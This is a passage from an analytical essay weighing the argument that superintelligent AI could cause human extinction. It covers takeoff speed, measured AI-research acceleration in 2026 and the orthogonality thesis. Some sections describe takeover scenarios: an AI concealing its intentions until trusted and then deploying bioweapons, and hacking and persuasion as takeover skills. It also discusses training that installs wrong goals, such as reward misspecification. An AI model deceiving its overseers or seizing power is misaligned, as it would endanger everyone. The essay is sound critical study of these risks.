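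He also argues that abilities tend to go together. Brock recounts that in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and inferred that a common factor lay behind their scores. Psychologists call this factor *g*, for general intelligence. Alexander cites research that found similar patterns in rats and primates, and a general factor across animal species. He says the same holds for AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

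This is strong evidence that engineers don't have to build each ability from scratch, but weaker evidence that one system will surpass people at everything. Suppose four successive models score 40, 60, 80 and 95 at mathematics, and 10, 12, 13 and 14 at judging character, on scales where a human expert scores 50. Both scores rise with each model, but the last model is still far below the expert at judging character, despite being far above the expert at mathematics.

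The pattern may not be evidence of a common mechanism either. Each new GPT has had more training and computing power than the one before, which could improve many separate mechanisms at once, just as a child's reading and running both improve with age. So Pinker could be right that intelligence consists of many mechanisms, and Alexander could also be right that they will all keep improving.

### What thinking cannot supply

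Pinker's point about knowledge is stronger than his point about mechanisms, and Dominitz and Manski make it precise in their work on missing data. Their example is a survey that some people don't answer. The average for the whole population is the respondents' average times their share of the population, plus the non-respondents' average times theirs. The survey supplies everything except the non-respondents' average. If the outcome is yes or no, that average could be anything from 0 to 1.

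Recent American election polls often have response rates below 2 per cent. If exactly 2 per cent respond and 55 per cent of them support a candidate, then on this evidence alone the candidate's true support could be anywhere between 1.1 and 99.1 per cent. A poll ten times as large with the same response rate would not narrow that range. Pollsters can narrow it only by collecting a different kind of data or by assuming something about the people who didn't answer, such as that they vote like those who did.

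Medicine has a similar gap. Nobody can observe how a patient who received one treatment would have fared with another, so doctors have to infer it from other patients. A machine a million times faster than a doctor would have to do the same, because the records don't contain the missing facts.

This rules out omniscience, but Bostrom's definition only requires a machine to outperform people, who lack the same facts. A machine could do so by choosing more informative experiments or noticing a relevant record in another field. Dominitz and Manski doubt that current AI systems are on course to do this. In their view, an intelligent decision-maker considers a realistic range of possibilities, neither so narrow that it rests on unfounded assumptions nor so wide that it ignores good evidence. They see no sign that today's machine-learning systems will get this balance right more often than people.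 This skill is especially hard to train because no program can determine whether an assumption is reasonable.

### Answers that a program can check

A program can check a mathematical proof, however, and AI had some of its most striking successes in 2026 in mathematics. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports a computer-checked AI proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each came with a $1 million reward. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which is a conjecture about prime numbers. Others have since verified the proof.

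These results came sooner than many careful people expected. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one in July of that year.

Mathematical proof suits machines because a program can check every step. Suppose a model finds a correct proof only once in a thousand attempts. If it makes 5,000 attempts and a checker throws out the failures, the chance of getting at least one correct proof is over 99 per cent. Without a checker, someone who picks an attempt at random has only a one in a thousand chance of picking a correct proof. The checker can also be used in training to reward correct proofs millions of times without anyone reading them.

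Other kinds of work have no such checker. Suppose someone asks a model which of two research proposals is better. No program can check the answer, and carrying out both projects to compare the results could take years. Experts can give an opinion sooner, but they are slower than a program and may disagree. AI's success in mathematics is therefore only weak evidence that it will do equally well at such work.

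Progress on such tasks might also slow near the human level if people provide the marks. A model would then learn to produce what people rate highly, and the marks would carry little information about how to do better than the people giving them. The model might still beat any single judge by averaging out the judges' individual mistakes, but it could not easily correct a mistake they all share.

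Many tasks are harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a research proposal. An election forecast is easy to check, but only after the vote, and a new drug needs a trial that may take years. A machine can learn from such results, but it has to wait for them, and some are expensive to get or too rare for it to learn much from.

Williams is sceptical of the strongest predictions about superintelligence and thinks it may turn out more uneven and less powerful than their supporters expect. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments are about the speed and scale of progress, not its direction. The mathematical results fit this view, because they show how quickly AI can improve when a program can check its answers, but not how far it will get on other tasks.

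### Which abilities matter

The extinction argument may not need a system that is better than people at virtually everything. Robbins asks, "Smarter at what?" Bloodhounds are much better than people at following a scent, and pigeons are much better at finding their way home, but these abilities have not given either animal any power over people. If a machine and humanity came into conflict, the outcome would depend on the abilities relevant to that conflict.

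Pinker's November essay opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025 that Alexander helped write. The AI waits until people believe it is safe, releases biological weapons in major cities and uses drones to kill the survivors. Pinker doesn't find this believable, but the scenario does show how few skills an AI might need to kill everyone. It would have to excel at biology, manufacturing and hiding its intentions, but it wouldn't need to write good novels or choose between research proposals.

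Some skills useful for a takeover are also easy to practise. An attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, and Williams notes that AI systems found thousands of previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software in 2026. Persuasion often gives quick results too, such as whether someone sends money, and a system that talks to millions of people gets many chances to learn what works.

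A system could not, however, rehearse an entire takeover in the real world, and a failed attempt might expose it. It would have to predict how governments, armies and companies would react to something that had never happened before, and no program can check such predictions in advance. Simulations would help only if they were accurate.

Uneven ability could therefore make a system either more or less dangerous than Bostrom's definition suggests. A system that was strong in the right areas might be able to do enormous harm long before it met the definition. But a plan with many stages can fail if the system is bad at just one of them. The system might pay people to do that part, although they could refuse or report it.

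The argument could therefore rely on a weaker version of step 1, in which the system is better than the people resisting it at whatever skills decide the outcome, and good enough at the rest to avoid a fatal mistake. This is easier to achieve than superiority in virtually all domains, but harder to test for, because nobody knows in advance exactly which skills will decide the outcome.

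## How a system could pass from human level to far beyond it

Even the weaker version of step 1 requires someone to build a system well ahead of people at the skills that decide the outcome. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would begin only after people had built a machine that surpassed them. Later writers, including Bostrom, start the process at about human level, with AI doing more and more of the work of improving AI. Each round leaves the system better equipped for the next, as Harris explains in *Summary*, an outline of a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad.

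An intelligence explosion might not follow, although Good wrote that it "unquestionably" would, because the gains from each redesign could shrink. If the first redesign made a system 10 per cent better, the second 5 per cent, the third 2.5 per cent, and so on, the system would end up only about 21 per cent better than it began, even if the redesigns went on forever.

### Bostrom's formula

In his 2014 book, Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as the optimisation power applied to it divided by its recalcitrance. Optimisation power is skilled design effort from the system itself, its developers or the rest of the world. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve the system further. Progress can therefore speed up because more effort goes in or because further improvements become easier.

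At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point after which the system itself supplies most of it. From then on, effort depends on intelligence, *I*. If effort grows in proportion to *I*^a and recalcitrance in proportion to *I*^b, the formula becomes

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*^p, where *p* = *a* − *b*

The constant *c* sets the overall pace. Suppose a system that is twice as intelligent does twice as much useful design work, so *a* is 1. If each gain is as hard as the last, *b* is 0 and *p* is 1. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, *b* is 1 and *p* is 0, and intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If each advance makes the next one easier, *b* is negative and *p* is above 1.

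In the table below, human level is 1 and *c* is 1 per year, so in every case the system starts out improving at 100 per cent a year.

| | *p* = ½ | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 9.9 months | 8.3 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 14.1 months | 8.3 months | 3 months |
| Third doubling | 19.9 months | 8.3 months | 1.5 months |
| Time to reach 100 times human level | 18 years | 4.6 years | 11.9 months |

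When *p* is ½, the system reaches 36 times human level after ten years, but by then its growth has slowed to 17 per cent a year. When *p* is 1, growth is exponential, and the system reaches about 22,000 times human level in the same period. When *p* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes six months, the second takes three, and so on. These times add up to one year, at which point the formula gives infinite intelligence.

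No real machine could be infinitely intelligent, so the formula must stop working before that point, when the system meets some limit. Growth isn't necessarily fast when *p* is above 1. If *p* is 1.1, the formula reaches infinity after ten years, and the curve looks almost exponential for the first year. A large *c* can make up for a small *p*. With *p* at ½ and *c* at 10, the system would reach 100 times human level in under two years.

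The value of *p* also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the same history could give a *p* of 1 on the original scale and 0 on the logarithmic one. Economists who study the subject mostly avoid this problem by measuring how much computing power is saved by better algorithms, the methods for building and training AI.

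### Slow, moderate and fast

Bostrom calls the passage from human level to superintelligence a takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one "minutes, hours, or days" (quoted in Luuk, 2026, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*). Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable. Luuk also quotes Yudkowsky, who in 2008 expected a self-improving AI to reach superintelligence within weeks of passing a critical point.

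By these definitions, even the case in which *p* is 2 is a moderate takeoff, because it takes about a year. But the system would take the first six months to go from human level to twice human level, and the takeoff would end only three and a half days after it reached 100 times human level. People watching it might reasonably think for most of the year that they had plenty of time.

### What determines *p*

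*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divides *p* into parts that companies could measure. Better algorithms can make the next improvement easier or harder to find. They also make AI models more capable, so the models can do more research. The economists measure each of these effects by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1 per cent.

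Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes models 0.8 per cent more capable, and a 1 per cent gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.5 per cent. That loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. If the direct effect of better algorithms on further discovery adds 0.5, the total, which is *p* for algorithms, is 0.9. Because *p* is below 1, progress would gradually slow unless people kept adding researchers and computers.

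The strength of the loop can change as AI improves. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use ten units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process ends up needing no computing at all, the total falls only from twenty units to ten. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, a program that uses its chips at 50 per cent efficiency can at most double that efficiency.

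Human work could be a limit in the same way if AI could write code but not choose promising ideas. *p* would stay high only if AI kept taking over the remaining tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this with two numbers: how much a technical advance increases the research a computer can do, and how much it shrinks the share of tasks only people can do.

### Thorstad and Chalmers

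In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) criticises the claim that self-improving agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that its defenders instead rely on "undersupported growth assumptions".

One of Thorstad's reasons is that ideas get harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Another is that research needs many inputs, and the scarcest one limits progress. Chips also face physical limits, because their components are already close to the size of atoms and can't keep shrinking. Finally, he points out that exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains in tasks such as chess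 and weather forecasting.

The figures for chips weaken the case for an intelligence explosion less than they seem to. Doubling every two years for 42 years makes chips about two million times as dense, and an 18-fold rise in researchers was enough to sustain that. In an intelligence explosion, the researchers would themselves be software, so if algorithms became twice as efficient, the same computers could run twice as many of them. If the number of chip researchers had grown as fast as chip density, it would have risen two-million-fold instead of 18-fold. Assuming twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, the figures imply a *p* of about 1.8. So *p* can stay above 1 even when ideas get harder to find.

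Thorstad's point about linear gains is harder to assess. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear gains in rating may not mean slow progress. But the estimate of 1.8 assumes that better technology increases research effort proportionally, and Thorstad is right that nobody has shown this for intelligence.

In 2010, David Chalmers gave the best-known philosophical defence of the idea that AI could go from human level to far beyond it. He argued that if people build human-level AI by a method they can keep improving, they will soon build a system more intelligent than any human. That system would be better than people at designing AI, so it could design one more intelligent than itself. After enough rounds, the resulting system would be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above mice.

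The argument that AI systems could keep designing more intelligent successors depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks it unlikely that returns would shrink with every round, because small differences between people can make large differences to what they design. For example, Alan Turing's abilities were not vastly greater than an average person's, but he helped to invent the computer.

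Thorstad doesn't think Chalmers or Bostrom overcomes the case for scepticism. The Turing example shows that a small advantage can have large effects, but the thesis has to hold through repeated rounds of improvement, even after the easiest discoveries have been made. Turing also worked at the start of a field, when one person could still discover its foundations.

Later writers have used estimates instead of examples. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that Ho and Whitfill used historical data to estimate the returns to AI research, *r*, in three areas. This is the number of times algorithms double in efficiency when research effort doubles. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. If AI could do all the work of human researchers and computing power were not a limit, any *r* above 1 would mean a *p* above 1.

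This is better evidence than the comparison with Turing, and it suggests that diminishing returns alone wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion. But it covers only a few years, when research effort and computing power were both growing quickly.

### Whether computing power is the limit

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas and to run any AI systems that help them. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but they still shared the same computers for experiments, most might have to wait to run theirs. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

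Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how easily one input, such as research labour, can replace another, such as computing. Suppose a company relies equally on the two, and AI gives it 100 times as much research labour with no more computing. If σ is 2, total research effort rises 30-fold. If σ is 1, it rises tenfold. If σ is ½, it doesn't quite double, and even unlimited labour could only double it.

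Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1, an explosion can happen only if ideas get so much easier to find as algorithms improve that a fixed number of human researchers would already cause one. They consider this fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that AI labour grow faster than ideas get harder to find.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on wages, staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion. But the largest models also grew, so the price of an experiment on a nearly full-sized model rose faster than wages. When they count these experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate of σ is about zero.

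Neither estimate is very reliable. They come from 27 combinations of company and year, and when Whitfill and Wu adjust how they calculate computing costs, the higher one falls to 0.89, which is below the threshold. They also assume that each company always spent a third as much computing on research as on training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work that didn't directly shape a released model. Using the wrong fraction would not matter much if the true fraction stayed the same over time, but the results could be badly wrong if it changed.

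Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. If a researcher can learn what they need from a model a thousandth of the size, the same computers can run a thousand times as many tests. A more capable AI might design better small tests, but it still couldn't use them to study behaviour that appears only in the largest models.

### Experiments that thinking cannot speed up

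Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, focuses more on experiments outside computers. He treats intelligence as skill at choosing which hypothesis to test. A more intelligent agent wastes fewer tests, but each test takes just as long. If useful hypotheses are very rare, an agent that always picks a useful one will advance ten times as fast as one that knows which to pick only a tenth of the time. It can't go any faster, because it already wastes no tests.

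In Luuk's simulations, a system that chose perfectly took 9.4 units of time to make all the available discoveries when tests were quick, as in software, and 902 units when each test took 100 times as long. This slowdown follows largely from the assumption that intelligence cannot shorten a test. A real system might find a faster method, run many tests at once or learn the answer from old data. But it couldn't make an animal age or a crop grow overnight, and it wouldn't always have a substitute for such slow tests.

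Luuk accepts that this limit mostly doesn't apply to purely digital work. AI research is mostly digital, so the need for physical experiments may do little to slow an intelligence explosion. It is a bigger obstacle to what the system does next, because a superintelligence that needed a new kind of weapon or factory might still have to spend months testing it.

### What companies measured in 2026

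In November, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published the most detailed outside study of these effects so far. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

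Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduces the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

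METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration. Its staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it, though they were very unsure. They found no bottleneck holding progress back, but said AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

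In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. In a November follow-up, it estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

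These figures are not shares of all research. Even if agents did 46 per cent of the whole job instantly, and people did the rest at their old speed, the job would go only 1.85 times as fast. The researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate depends partly on their choices. People still decide which ideas to pursue, according to OpenAI's September report.

Anthropic's own announcement was a forecast rather than a second measurement to set beside METR's, though it came from people with unusually good information. The company's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI research by AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works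 at METR but not on this study, thought the report showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

### What the measurements imply about *p*

A doubling in the rate of progress does not show that *p* is above 1. If a company gives all its researchers coding agents, progress might jump to twice its old rate and stay there. That would raise *c* and leave *p* unchanged. To tell the difference, researchers need to know whether the rate would keep rising as AI improves if budgets stayed the same.

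A rough guess is still possible. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, so a year at double speed would make them nine times as efficient. If that ninefold gain were the only reason for the doubling, *p* would be about 1.3, but it almost certainly wasn't. METR thought that other factors probably contributed in late 2025, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique like this can speed up progress even if AI does nothing to speed up AI research.

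Cunningham and colleagues attempted a proper estimate in September, before METR published its report. They calculated that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimated the actual effect at 9 per cent, which puts *p* below 1, although they think the effect has been growing.

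That verdict depends on their assumption that the returns to research are 1. If the true value were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the required effect would fall from 15 to about 8 per cent, and 9 per cent would be enough. Given the evidence from 2026, *p* could therefore be above or below 1.

Cotra draws a more dramatic conclusion from METR's figure, suggesting that AI may have made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Progress comes from training with more computing power as well as from better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers are only one input to better algorithms, so their labour would have to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra reaches about ten after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. If such gains compound, she warns,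 a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The same reasoning shows that returns diminish steeply. If algorithms normally account for half of all progress, doubling the overall pace takes nine times as much labour, and quadrupling it takes 49 times as much, even before ideas get harder to find. An explosion would require AI to keep supplying increases in labour this large. It might, since software is easy to copy, but a tenfold gain this year doesn't prove that another will follow.

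METR's evidence also comes mainly from tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI's progress in such narrow abilities could accelerate in a self-sustaining way while its broader abilities improved much more slowly. For example, *p* could be above 1 for writing efficient code but well below 1 for political judgement.

### Whether the extinction argument needs a fast takeoff

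None of the five steps depends on speed. A system that took eighteen years to reach 100 times human level would be just as capable as one that took a weekend. Step 1 also doesn't require self-improvement, since human researchers with growing budgets might build such a system without it. Thorstad's objections would refute step 1 only if they showed that progress would stop close to human level, as it did in the example that ended 21 per cent above its starting point. If they show only that progress will be slow, they make the danger less urgent but don't refute the argument.

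Speed matters more to steps 2 and 4. In a slow takeoff, developers could test each new system, find faults in its goals and correct them before building the next. This would help with faults that show up in tests, but a system could pass every test for the wrong reasons, however many years the developers had.

Speed also affects whether one system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to prevail against all others combined. Two projects might follow the same curve six months apart, with *c* again at 1. If *p* is 2, then after eleven months the leader is at 12 times human level and its rival is at 1.7 times. If *p* is 1, the leader always stays about 1.6 times as intelligent as its rival. If *p* is ½, the leader's proportional lead shrinks to 9 per cent after ten years.

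A slow takeoff would therefore probably produce many systems of similar ability, and no single one could overpower the rest. People might use some of them to watch the others. That would be much less reassuring if the systems all came from similar training and had the same fault in their goals.

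## Why a more intelligent system might still pursue the wrong goal

The extinction argument also needs step 2, that the superintelligent system's goal omits human survival or gives it too little weight. Many people doubt this step because they expect a system far more intelligent than us to see that killing everyone is wrong, or at least that nobody asked for it. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that the system will see either.

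### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom imagines a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. The axes are orthogonal, meaning they cross at right angles, so a point's position on one doesn't limit its position on the other. His thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. "More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A goal also has to connect with how the system makes decisions, which may require some intelligence. And a system that strongly wanted to be unintelligent, and could rewrite itself, might not stay intelligent for long. None of these exceptions prevents a highly intelligent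 system from having a trivial goal.

The main argument for the thesis is that intelligence, in Bostrom's sense of skill at finding means to ends, can serve any end. An AI could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and greater intelligence would only make it better at counting them.

Bostrom thinks the idea of a more intelligent system pursuing the wrong goal seems odd to us because we judge all minds by human ones. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were almost identical compared with the full range of possible minds. An AI need not care even about food, injury or offspring, which an alien probably would because it would have evolved.

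The thesis also gets some support from David Hume, who held that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, a machine could learn any number of facts about right and wrong without acquiring a new goal. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs can motivate people without a desire, a machine might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or become extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs. It might also have nothing resembling human beliefs and desires.

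### Possible minds and likely minds

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and people will build only a few of them. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a logically possible goal can still be hard to give to a machine. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers defend this modest claim about possibility but then rely on a stronger one, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI.

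It is fair to criticize the argument that a superintelligence will probably ignore human survival because most possible goals do. Developers don't choose goals at random, just as authors don't choose letters at random. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most books are not, because their authors chose the letters deliberately.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes more cautiously that if agents with most possible goals would tend to seek something dangerous, such as power, nobody should be extremely confident before releasing an agent that it won't do the same. The agent's intelligence wouldn't justify that confidence.

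In 2012, Bostrom made one claim about likelihood, that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with human values. This was plausible when people expected programmers to write the goal in code, but it is much less plausible for language models, which learn from human writing and would be hard to train to care only about sand.

### Whether reason leads to morality

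Some philosophers would reject the thesis. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) contrasts it with the Kantian tradition, in which greater rationality makes an agent better at understanding morality and acting on it. On this view, a superintelligence would work out that killing everyone is wrong and therefore not do it.

Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that intelligence would ensure a system pursues the right goal only if three conditions held. Some moral claims would have to be objectively true (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, and knowing them would have to compel the agent to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers disagree about every part of it.

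Bostrom suggests that a machine could plan brilliantly while lacking whatever faculty people use to recognise moral facts. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares normally about his future pain except for any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than a slight headache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be superb at planning, and could easily schedule all his dental work for Tuesdays. A Kantian could reply that reasoning this well requires the moral faculty, and the example doesn't settle the matter.

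Even a perfectly moral machine might still kill us. Häggström, following Bostrom's 2014 book, points out that if the true morality were to create as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence would have a moral reason to turn all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and give up almost everything else.

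### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis but deny that it supports the extinction argument. They think the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people worry about losing control of a superintelligence, they imagine general intelligence, a mind like ours but better. But the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue a given goal without questioning it. A general intelligence could reflect on its goals and change them, as people do.

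Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. In the usual story, it realises that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet it never realises that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no reason why it would realise the first two things but not the third. They contrast a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may see that a battle isn't worth winning.

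Häggström replies that the machine could consider other goals, but would judge them by its existing one. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether it should protect ecosystems instead. The only standard it has for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal it has.

A more intelligent system might change its goal under pressure. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to destroy a paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. In return, the stronger AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The maximiser accepts, but does so for the sake of the paperclips. Müller and Cannon's general similarly gives up the battle to win the war.

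This is a good reply if the machine has one fixed final goal. Häggström admits that it is somewhat circular as an answer to people who doubt a very intelligent agent could keep such a goal. People reconsider their goals partly because they care about several things at once. A banker who leaves her job to spend more time with her children already loved them when she took the job. Reflection could restrain a machine in the same way, but only if it already cared about something that gave it a reason not to harm us.

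### Values learned from human writing

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models do have human concerns, because they learn to predict human writing, which is full of human values. After "Killing innocent people is", a model is far more likely to write "wrong" than "a type of motor sport". If someone asks it to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it may propose new machinery or cheaper materials. Heylighen thinks it would never propose making paperclips out of people, even if it knew how, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models.

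He also doubts that a superintelligence with a single goal could function. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, too many for any computer to examine, and the real world offers far more possibilities. Animals cope because hunger, pain, fear and many other values direct their attention to what matters, but a machine that valued only paperclips would have no such guidance.

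Chess is an awkward example for Heylighen because computers play it far better than people without examining every sequence of moves, and they aim only to win. Programs such as AlphaZero learned which moves to examine by playing against themselves. A machine needs some way to ignore irrelevant possibilities, but it doesn't need human values to do that.

His point about human writing is stronger. It gives us a reason to expect language models to start out with many human concerns, though it doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which covers all possible agents. But human writing also includes murderers, tyrants and swindlers, and a model that predicts text well must be able to imitate them too. Its behavior in practice depends partly on later training, which can bring out some patterns and suppress others.

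Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built small language models to show how a more capable system could still pursue the wrong goal. They taught a model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. At first, the model acted as each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. The model came to act as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on A questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent. Its accuracy on B questions, which were identical apart from the label, fell from 40 per cent to zero.

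Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately made the set-up artificial, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. But the training changed which character the model played while leaving it able to answer the B questions.

### A system too clever to misunderstand

The most common objection to step 2 is that a system clever enough to defeat humanity would also understand what its makers meant. Hinton largely accepts this. In a September 2026 interview with *The Atlantic*, reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he imagined an AI assigned to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A "really smart" one would see that people want less carbon dioxide so they can live in a better world, and that getting rid of them probably isn't what they intended.

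The moderately intelligent system in this example could wipe out humanity but can't interpret a simple request, which is an odd combination. Current chatbots can interpret such requests but aren't capable of that kind of harm. Hinton, however, doesn't think understanding requests is enough to make a system safe. He said that greater intelligence might make people safer if a system's main concern were their well-being, but that the main concern of AI systems at present is "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

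Bostrom and others reply to the objection by pointing out that one can know what someone wants without wanting it too. A swindler may understand his victim's hopes perfectly without sharing them. In Häggström's example, a Go-playing machine could agree that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments and do it anyway, because it cares only about Go.

Bostrom's 2014 book uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases in which a system achieves its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. Examples include a machine that makes people smile by manipulating their faces and one that puts electrodes in its sponsor's brain. Adding rules may not help, because if the programmers forbid the first machine to interfere directly with facial muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. Understanding the programmers better would help the machine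 predict their objections, but it wouldn't change the machine's goal.

The reply works in these cases because Bostrom stipulates the final goal. It works less well for an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, which Thorstad (2026) quotes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. In it, people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read all the biomedical literature and thought of millions of compounds to test. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour to test the compounds on.

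A system that can read the whole medical literature can also understand the request. It would be endangering 8 billion people to prevent about 9 million deaths a year, or one every 3.5 seconds. It would do this only if its final goal were to satisfy the literal wording of the request, regardless of its purpose. That would be a strange way to build a machine that takes requests, and companies train chatbots to work out what users actually want.

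The objection therefore works against scenarios in which careless wording causes human extinction, but not against those in which training has given the machine some other goal.

### How training could install the wrong goal

Training can go wrong when developers reward the wrong thing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this reward misspecification, and defines it as the failure of a reward to rank a system's outputs in the order its developers would prefer.

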